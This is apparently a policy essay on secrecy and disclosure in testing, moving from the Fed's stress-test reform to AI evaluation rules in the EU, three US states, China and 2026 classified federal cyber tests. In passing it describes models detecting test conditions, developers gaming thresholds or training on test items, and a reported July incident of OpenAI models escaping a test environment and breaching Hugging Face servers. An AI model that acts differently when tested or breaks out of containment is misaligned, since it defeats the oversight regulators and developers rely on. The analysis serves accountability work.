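The banks asked for judgment in March 2025, but the two sides later agreed to pause the case. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) explains that the Fed had promised to disclose its models and to invite comments on scenarios and major model changes. In October the Fed published the proposal and the models. The proposal defines a model change as major if it could move any bank's capital result by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1.

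Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the tests had operated with limited transparency, unreasonable volatility and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). According to the proposal, academics, analysts and banks will find weaknesses in the models, and banks will plan better if they can predict their requirements. But banks could get some corrections under the old system. Goldman Sachs won an appeal in 2024, which the proposal cites as an example of useful feedback.

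Another argument against secrecy is economic. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, whose work the proposal cites, show in a mathematical model that a bank may avoid a socially useful investment if it doesn't know how a secret test will score the investment. A secret test of dangerous AI abilities could similarly make a developer hold back useful biology skills for fear of crossing a threshold.

Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, gave ten objections in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He expects banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to use temporary hedges that would fail in a real crisis. He also warns of a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements but not to those that are too generous. Students likewise challenged the answer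 keys that cost them marks. Academics and public interest groups can argue the other side, but the first draft scenario attracted only five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

The Fed had published its stress test models before it asked for comments on whether to disclose them. Barr pointed out that the Fed could not make the models secret again if the comments showed that disclosure was a mistake.

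According to Barr's statement, three of the revised models would have left the banks with about $115 billion more capital, or roughly one percentage point, in the 2024 or 2025 test because of new assumptions, not gaming. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last. The Fed acknowledged that disclosure could make gaming easier but didn't estimate by how much.

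### The position in late 2026

The Fed ran the 2026 test mostly on the 2025 models and froze the banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the new models. In his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this delay an example of the stagnation he had predicted. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since 2020. Because the models were mostly old and Barr had already described the scenario as one of the milder ones, this smaller drop is not a sign of gaming.

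The Fed adopted the reform on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. The reform took effect on November 2, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Fed has settled its models for the 2027 test and invited comments on further changes.

*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the final rules largely follow the proposals. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two results. The Fed expects the reform to halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

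Averaging could achieve that reduction without any disclosure. If x(t) is the result in year t, the average changes from one year to the next by

[x(t) + x(t − 1)] ÷ 2 − [x(t − 1) + x(t − 2)] ÷ 2 = [x(t) − x(t − 2)] ÷ 2

When results vary independently from year to year, this is typically half as large as the change in a single result. The banks' complaint about volatility was therefore a weak reason to publish the models, and their complaint that they couldn't check the calculation was a stronger one.

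Barr would have preferred to stop using the test to set capital requirements. According to Banking Dive, he would have had the Fed keep the test as a flexible tool for supervisors and raise the ordinary capital requirements. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, holds a similar view. The court in the Houston teachers' case favoured a similar remedy for secret scoring. However, ordinary capital requirements follow each bank's particular risks less closely.

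### Which features carry over to AI tests

The Fed's change of dates is the easiest feature to copy. An AI evaluator can require the developer to hand over a fixed version of its model, or a commitment computed from the model's files, before anyone outside sees the tasks. The developer then can't train that version on the tasks, but the protection lasts only until it trains its next model. The Fed has the same problem with its equations, which stay largely the same from year to year, but not with its scenario, which it rewrites.

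As in European road tests, an evaluator can announce the range of tasks, languages and tools it may use and draw the actual tasks afterwards. The tasks should also resemble ordinary use, since Volkswagen's software detected laboratory conditions and needed no secret information about the test. An AI model may similarly detect that it is being tested from a task's artificial setup, even if nobody has leaked the task.

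AI developers can prepare for a test more easily than banks can. A bank that wants a better result has to buy and sell assets, which costs money and may show up in its accounts. An AI developer, like Volkswagen, can change how its product behaves in a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. But cars are easier for outsiders to check than AI models. The West Virginia engineers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars, whereas most leading AI models run on their developers' computers, so outsiders can test the public version but can't confirm that it is the version the regulator saw.

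Engineers could also check laboratory emissions results directly by measuring a car's exhaust emissions on a real road. Tests of dangerous AI abilities lack such a check, because an evaluator can't let a model help with a real biological attack to find out whether its test score was too low. Bank stress tests are more like AI tests in this respect, since only a real crisis would show whether the Fed's estimates were right.

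## What AI laws require to be disclosed, and to whom

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires a developer to publish a test's questions or answer key. AI law has no counterpart to New York's truth-in-testing law for exams. Three American states require public summaries of tests for dangerous abilities, and regulators in the EU and China can see more than the public. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the EU's arrangement, in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences that must keep it confidential.

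The laws cover different products. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The American state laws cover frontier models, which they define as models trained with a very large amount of computing. China's rules cover generative AI services that companies offer to the public.

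In the table, "standard grounds" are the reasons for redaction that California, New York and Illinois all accept: the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and compliance with other laws.

| Law | What the developer must disclose about tests | Recipient | Permitted redactions | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test procedures, metrics, logs and signed reports, plus access to the test data | Regulators, and outside examiners for some systems | None listed, but recipients must keep secrets | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products |
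| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A description of the test data and, for the riskiest models, of evaluation methods and results | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | None listed, but recipients must keep secrets | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, the Commission's own evaluations | Access to the model | European Commission and its experts | None listed, but recipients must keep secrets | August 2, 2026 |
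| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A report with results and samples of inputs and outputs | EU AI Office, with a summary for the public where needed | Public summary only: commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Published July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Public | Standard grounds | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act, 2025 text | A safety protocol that describes the testing procedure | Public, with a fuller copy for state officials on request | Public copy: trade secrets, public safety, privacy and legally protected information | Replaced by the 2026 text |
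| New York, RAISE Act, 2026 text | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Public | Standard grounds | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same summaries, plus an audit report | Public, with unredacted material for the auditor | Standard grounds, except towards the auditor | January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 |
| China, generative AI services | The company's own test questions and results | Internet regulator | None listed | August 15, 2023, with the current standard from November 1, 2025 |

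### Public summaries in three American states

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of its wording. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law requires these developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One example is expert-level help with a biological weapon.

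When these developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be. A developer that ran the invented virology test itself could probably comply by writing that its model scored 62% and that further testing found no serious danger. Readers would not see a sample task and could not tell how close the model came to being judged a serious danger.

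The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But an outsider who has only the summary can rarely tell whether it is misleading. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

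The standard grounds for redaction do not cover the most common reason for keeping tests secret, which is to stop developers from training on them. A developer could claim that its test questions are a trade secret, or argue that publishing a biology task would endanger the public, but it could not withhold harmless programming problems merely because publication would spoil the test. This hardly matters while the law requires only summaries, but it would matter if a state required more.

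Under California's SB 53, developers do not have to publish all their risk assessments. Developers often use a new model internally for months before they release it, and the bill originally required them to publish their assessments for that period too. An amendment removed this requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

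*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53. It says the law relies on companies to disclose evidence about risk and lets government bodies verify their claims. For test results, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries and incident reports, and employees can report wrongdoing, but SB 53 gives officials no routine right to see the tasks or the graded answers.

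### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work together as a national standard, because leading developers operate in all three states.

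The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, take no copies and limit its notes.

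Despite its wider access, the auditor only has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the developer commits to a virology test in its framework, the auditor can check that the developer ran the test and summarised the result honestly. The law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the answer key is correct or whether the test measures the right skill. Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified had faults of these kinds. Illinois also doesn't license its auditors, which some proposals would do.

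The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and if they ask for access, the developer may still redact the report on the standard grounds. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the full material.

### New York's replication clause

New York came closest to requiring proper records of tests. The RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to record "information on the specific tests and test results" they used, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The clause is in section 1421 of the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

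The clause required developers to keep test records but not to publish them. The same section required them to publish a separate document, the safety and security protocol, and to let state officials see a version with only the redactions that federal law required. It did not require them to show officials the test records. The clause mentioned third parties who could replicate a test, but it gave no third party a right to the records.

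It was also unclear what a third party would have needed to replicate the testing. Repeating the virology test exactly would require the 200 tasks, the answer key and the rubrics. If replication meant repeating only the procedure, the third party could commission 200 new tasks and might need only the instructions for writing and grading them. The phrase "testing procedure" fits this second reading somewhat better, but "specific tests" supports the first.

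The governor had signed on condition that the legislature would amend the act to bring it closer to California's, as Davis Polk, a law firm, explains. The amendment, signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the whole article and replaced it. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new section on transparency has no replication clause:

| | 2025 text | 2026 text |
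|---|---|---|
| Test records | Keep enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure | No such duty |
| Published account of testing | Detailed testing procedure, with redactions | Framework, with summaries of assessments and results |
| Unredacted documents | Keep for the model's time in use plus five years | Keep for five years |
| State officials' access | Safety protocol on request, nearly complete | No equivalent in the transparency section |
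| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Dropping the record-keeping clause did little to protect tests, because a developer can keep its own records without exposing the questions to anyone new and contaminating the test. Those records would help an investigator after an accident, or after an employee alleged that the company had misreported a score. Without the clause, a developer can summarise a result and later be unable to show how it was obtained.

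The clause would have created a problem for held-out tests, however, because a developer can't keep replicable records of questions that an outside evaluator has hidden from it. If the law had required those records anyway, evaluators would have had to give their tests to the companies they were testing. The 2025 text avoided this by requiring records only "as and when reasonably possible". A better version would put the duty to keep records on whoever holds the questions.

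New York could bring back something similar without a new statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may issue regulations, including further reporting or publication requirements. The classified federal tests under Executive Order 14409 are separate from these state laws.

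### Test data for high-risk systems in Europe

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires more than the state laws do. Before selling one, a developer must prepare technical documentation. The Act's Annex IV, which the European Commission publishes online as *Annex 4*, requires this documentation to cover the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics used to measure accuracy and possible discrimination. It must also include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

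The test data itself is not part of the documentation, but authorities can get it. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national regulators "full access", which can be remote, to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and necessary for their work. Source code is harder to obtain. A regulator must give reasons, show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and have exhausted other ways of checking or found them insufficient.

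Annex VII gives similar access to notified bodies, the independent organisations that examine some products before sale. A notified body that is not satisfied with the developer's tests must run adequate tests itself. But the Act lets developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products, so notified bodies often have no role.

For software that ranks job applicants, the test data might be 5,000 old applications with the correct decision for each. A regulator that has them can check the decisions for errors and recompute the software's score. This is close to auditor-only access, with the regulator as the auditor. But the regulator's right of access covers data that the developer used, and a developer can't hand over a held-out test it has never seen.

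Regulators will have to wait for most of this material. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier delayed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

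Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, and also the effective conduct of inspections, investigations and audits (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An authority could use the second ground to withhold its test questions, even if they had no commercial value, because they would no longer work in the next inspection if released. The state laws do not allow redactions on this ground.

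Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming trade secrecy for basic facts about how a system works. Trade secrecy should be a weaker reason for withholding information from a regulator than from the public, because the regulator has a duty of confidentiality.

### Descriptions of tests for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are less demanding about test data, although this category includes the most capable models. Developers must describe the type, origin, number of items and main characteristics of the data they used for testing, and how they selected it. For models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* also requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's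 limitations. Developers may use public evaluation methods or others.

In Truong and colleagues' terms, Annex XI requires developers to document a test's design and results, but not its content. Only officials receive this documentation, and Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that developers must give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The Act requires a public summary of a general-purpose model's training content, but not of its tests.

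The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing is voluntary, and most leading Western developers have signed, though Meta refused. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on it. The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

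An input is normally a test question, so the Code does require developers to disclose some test content to the regulator. Five samples are enough to judge the format and difficulty of a test, but not its error rate. If 18% of the answers in a key are wrong, the chance that five random questions include none of them is

(1 − 0.18)⁵ ≈ 37%

With 20 questions, it falls to about 2%. The AI Office should therefore use its right to ask for more whenever a decision depends on one test.

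The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The Code also protects tests from developers. Signatories give independent evaluators access to their models after release, and promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission. Signatories may still store and analyse the results to assess or reduce risk. This promise is clearer than OpenAI's verbal agreement over FrontierMath, and the AI Office supervises the Code. But an outsider would struggle to detect a breach, because the methods for finding contamination in a trained model are unreliable.

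### When the Commission runs the test

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. It can do so when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

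The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) addresses the risk that a developer will record the Commission's questions. The Commission may order the developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. It can also demand the model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) or access to the computers that host the model. It may ask for the same access as the developer's own employees have.

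An order to stop logging works only if the developer obeys it, which the Commission may find hard to confirm from outside. The Commission could better protect the test by taking the weights and running the model on its own computers, but this would be riskier for the developer, whose most valuable asset would leave its control. The regulation sets no preference between these options and requires only that the access suit the purpose of the evaluation.

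The rules on experts resemble those for the Illinois auditor, except that the Commission chooses the experts. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer under evaluation, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep the material secure. The developer under evaluation may object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent.

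Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can then ask to see the file, and receives the documents mentioned in the findings with confidential passages removed. A small number of named outside lawyers and outside technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not show it to the developer.

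The Detroit Edison company offered its employees' union much the same terms when it proposed to show its tests only to a psychologist. An outside expert could recompute a disputed score without revealing the questions to the developer. But the right doesn't extend to the Commission's own confidential information and internal documents, and the regulation doesn't specify whether this exclusion covers a test that the Commission wrote. If it does, a developer could be fined based on a score that not even its experts can check, much as the Houston teachers faced dismissal over scores they couldn't check. The Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, so it could avoid the problem by releasing the questions to the experts.

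### China's question banks

In China, a company must test a generative AI service with questions it writes itself before offering the service to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee explained how to carry out the assessment in technical document TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced that document in November 2025 and kept the company-written question banks.

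The 2024 document requires a main bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright. The company draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first. It may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled from the second, which contains acceptable questions about subjects such as Chinese history and politics, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all.

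The company includes its test questions in the filing, which officials can read in full but the public can't see. The list of risks, the size of the question banks and the pass marks are public. This resembles the public design and private content that Truong and colleagues recommend, except that the company knows every question. The company can adjust the model until it passes, so a pass is weak evidence of how the model would answer questions that the company didn't write.

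Officials appear to make up for this with questions of their own. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator's staff put large batches of questions to companies' models, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said it failed for unclear reasons, then spent months consulting its peers and making adjustments before it passed. Economic models of hidden rules predict this behaviour, which favours companies with well-informed contacts. The published standard doesn't explain how officials choose their questions.

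### Trade secrets and takings

American developers have a constitutional argument against forced publication. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. A law that makes a company publish a trade secret destroys the secret's value, which may amount to a taking.

Test content can easily qualify as a trade secret, which is usually defined as information that has commercial value because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives the example of a new and very efficient testing procedure that a competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer might then lawfully redact the whole procedure from its public documents.

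The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. A later law allowed the agency to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy for data it submitted while the government promised confidentiality, so publishing that data could be a taking. The company had no such expectation for data it submitted after the new law, because it knew the terms when it handed the data over.

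Companies may not need a promise of secrecy to reasonably expect it. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients where this could reduce health risks. The court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed tobacco companies to keep their ingredients secret.

A state can answer this argument in several ways. It can announce the disclosure rule before companies develop or submit the material, as in the second half of the Monsanto case. It can make disclosure a condition of a benefit, such as a registration or protection from lawsuits. It can also pay compensation, since the Constitution forbids only taking without payment. Hattingh thinks other constitutional objections, such as the claim that a disclosure law compels companies to speak, are less likely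 to succeed against a rule limited to facts about safety.

In September 2025, Hattingh wrote about draft bills in four states and warned that unconditional protection for trade secrets would lead developers to expect it, strengthening their case against stricter laws later. He proposed barring developers from redacting a trade secret that the public needs in order to understand a catastrophic risk, and giving the state a procedure for challenging redactions.

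The redaction rules that California, New York and Illinois later adopted include neither change. All three states let a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, however important the information is to the public. The Illinois auditor can check whether a developer followed the redaction rules, but Hattingh doubts that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or the expertise to settle a disputed claim. New York can adopt stricter rules more easily than the other two, because developers there know that a regulator may add publication requirements and can less easily argue that they expected permanent secrecy.

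The takings argument is strongest against public disclosure, which ends the secret. It is much weaker against access for a regulator or auditor who must keep the material confidential, because the secret then keeps most of its commercial value. Monsanto had already given the agency its data and was complaining about publication. A state that had its officials check an answer key would therefore face less constitutional risk than one that published the questions, and would do less damage to the test.

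## The classified US tests of 2026

State laws leave most testing of frontier models to their developers and require public summaries. In June 2026 the federal government began building its own review, and it has published much less about it. It keeps secret the test questions, the threshold, the detailed rules of the review and the verdicts. The usual reasons for keeping a test secret are good reasons to hide the questions, but they are much weaker for the rules and the verdicts.

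### From public reports to a classified benchmark

The government used to publish some of its evaluations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, and May 1, 2026. A few days later, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

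On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(a) gives federal agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, that phrase refers to the threshold, but Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* takes it to include the final decision on each model. Developers and researchers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

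Section 3(b) orders a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified, but not the framework.

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. CAISI had been publishing results before the order.

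Three days later, the Commerce Department showed what an adverse finding could lead to when it used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the restrictions on June 30. The framework didn't exist yet, so the department wasn't acting under it.

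### A framework that only companies have seen

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official as explaining that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On August 4, officials presented the framework to companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies among those present.

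Even these companies may not have a copy. They sent back changes to a draft, but by September they were "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Leaks have revealed part of the contents. People briefed on the August meetings told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk (another article titled *Scoop*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" is clearly defined. Companies should submit a version close to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access.

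Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt for now. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

### The freedom-of-information suit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue an agency that doesn't provide them. On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It sued the agencies on September 1.

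In its complaint, Protect Democracy asked for "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", meaning the text, the terms on which companies take part and the criteria for early access to a model. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies.

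The White House science office released 132 pages in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that almost all of the text was redacted. The pages still showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on October 30 the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages:

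- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, is the only record the government identified on the legal basis.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release.

The government relied on three exemptions in the Act to withhold the framework. Exemption 1 protects national security information, and according to the letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". But this exemption applies only to properly classified material, and the official's remark in August suggested that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps someone classified it later, or the remark didn't apply to all of it.

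Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats. That law fits a company's reports better than it fits rules the government wrote. Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The protection for deliberations is a better reason to withhold a draft than the finished framework, though the protection for presidential communications might still apply.

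The Act also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government says it cannot release any part of the 60 pages. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

### Which secrets protect the test

The administration has said little about why it needs so much secrecy. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports its argument that some aspects of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. Test questions could help attackers, and developers could use them to game the result. Those two dangers don't apply equally to everything the government has withheld:

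| What is secret | Best reason for secrecy | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | They may contain working attacks, and a developer could train on them | Nothing while the test is in use |
| Details of the test design | Gaps in coverage would show which attacks the test misses | The broad abilities tested and how the agencies checked the test |
| Threshold | A developer could aim just below it | A description in words |
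| Definition of a covered model | Weak, since companies already know it | All of it |
| Review procedure | Security measures could help someone steal a model | Everything except those measures |
| Names of trusted partners | Customer lists are confidential, and the partners could become targets | The criteria for choosing them |
| Verdicts | A detailed finding could show how to defeat a safeguard | The verdict at release, and the details after a fix |
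| Legal basis | Lawyers' advice is confidential | The statute the government relies on |

The case for hiding the tasks is strong because both dangers apply to them. The restrictions on employees' access during the review may also help protect the tasks, if those restrictions stop the developer from reading what the testers type.

But classification also makes mistakes harder to find. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong, points out that most employees of AI companies don't have security clearances. Most independent researchers don't either. A classified answer key can contain as many errors as the one for Humanity's Last Exam, but far fewer people would be able to notice them. Outside examiners with clearances could check it, such as the federally funded research centres that one proposal would use as assessors.

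Whether to disclose the exact threshold is harder to decide. Suppose a model scores 60% and the threshold is also 60%. A developer that knows this can avoid the label by making the model fail slightly more often. If the developer knows only that the threshold is between 40% and 70%, with every value equally likely, the model has a two-thirds chance of being covered. Cutting its score to 50% still leaves a one-third chance. To be sure of avoiding the label, the developer has to push the score below 40%, and a drop that large is easier to notice.

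That is a reason to hide the number from developers, but it doesn't apply to attackers. Knowing that the threshold is 60% on an unknown test doesn't help anyone break into a computer, and the public doesn't learn much from it either. A description such as "the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help" would be more useful, and the agencies could publish it without giving developers an exact score to aim at. They could also publish a commitment to the number before they test any model, and reveal the number when they replace it. Outsiders could then check that the agencies had not changed the threshold for a favoured company.

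Keeping the review procedure from the public does nothing to prevent gaming, because the public has no model to submit and officials have already shown the procedure to several leading developers, who could misuse it. The executive order also discloses the main steps, including the 30 days of access and the role of the NSA director. Parts of the seven pages may be sensitive, such as the precautions against theft by employees, but officials could redact those parts and publish the rest.

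Publishing a verdict is less dangerous than publishing the findings behind it. A report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the problem. If the government said only that a model was covered, criminals would learn just that it is good at hacking, which its developer may already have advertised. California already requires the developer's own summary at release, so a one-line federal verdict at the same time would add little danger. NIST also promises to publish the scores from its own blind tests.

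A serious security incident in July gives some support for publishing detailed findings after a delay. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As Protect Democracy recounts in its complaint, OpenAI published a 37-page report about six weeks later. On the same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy argues that outside researchers can't tell whether the government's review covers this kind of failure. The agencies could address this concern by adding a sentence about the test's design.

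### Objections and replies

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the reported halt at CAISI. In a June 26 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's work on cyber risks and did not ask for the classified benchmark. He wrote that CAISI's reports help other researchers and warn businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. Since DeepSeek's models are open-weight, a foreign government can already test them, so hiding CAISI's results would keep little from it.

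The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria, and it criticises the government for not publishing results. Cato argues that a hidden evaluation can't give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, as it is supposed to. It also says people will suspect favouritism when the government clears a model, and may also suspect it when the government blocks one. Cato would publish more than Protect Democracy requested, since "criteria" could include the threshold. Protect Democracy's narrower request is easier to defend, because a developer could use an exact threshold to game the test.

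Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the August meeting that companies officials didn't brief also have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same complaint about the preview, where open-source developers were largely absent.

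The official who defended the secrecy partly answered this complaint by telling Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The exemption for open-weight models may even help their developers, who face fewer obstacles before release. But briefing more companies is a poor substitute for publication, because start-ups founded later will have missed the briefings.

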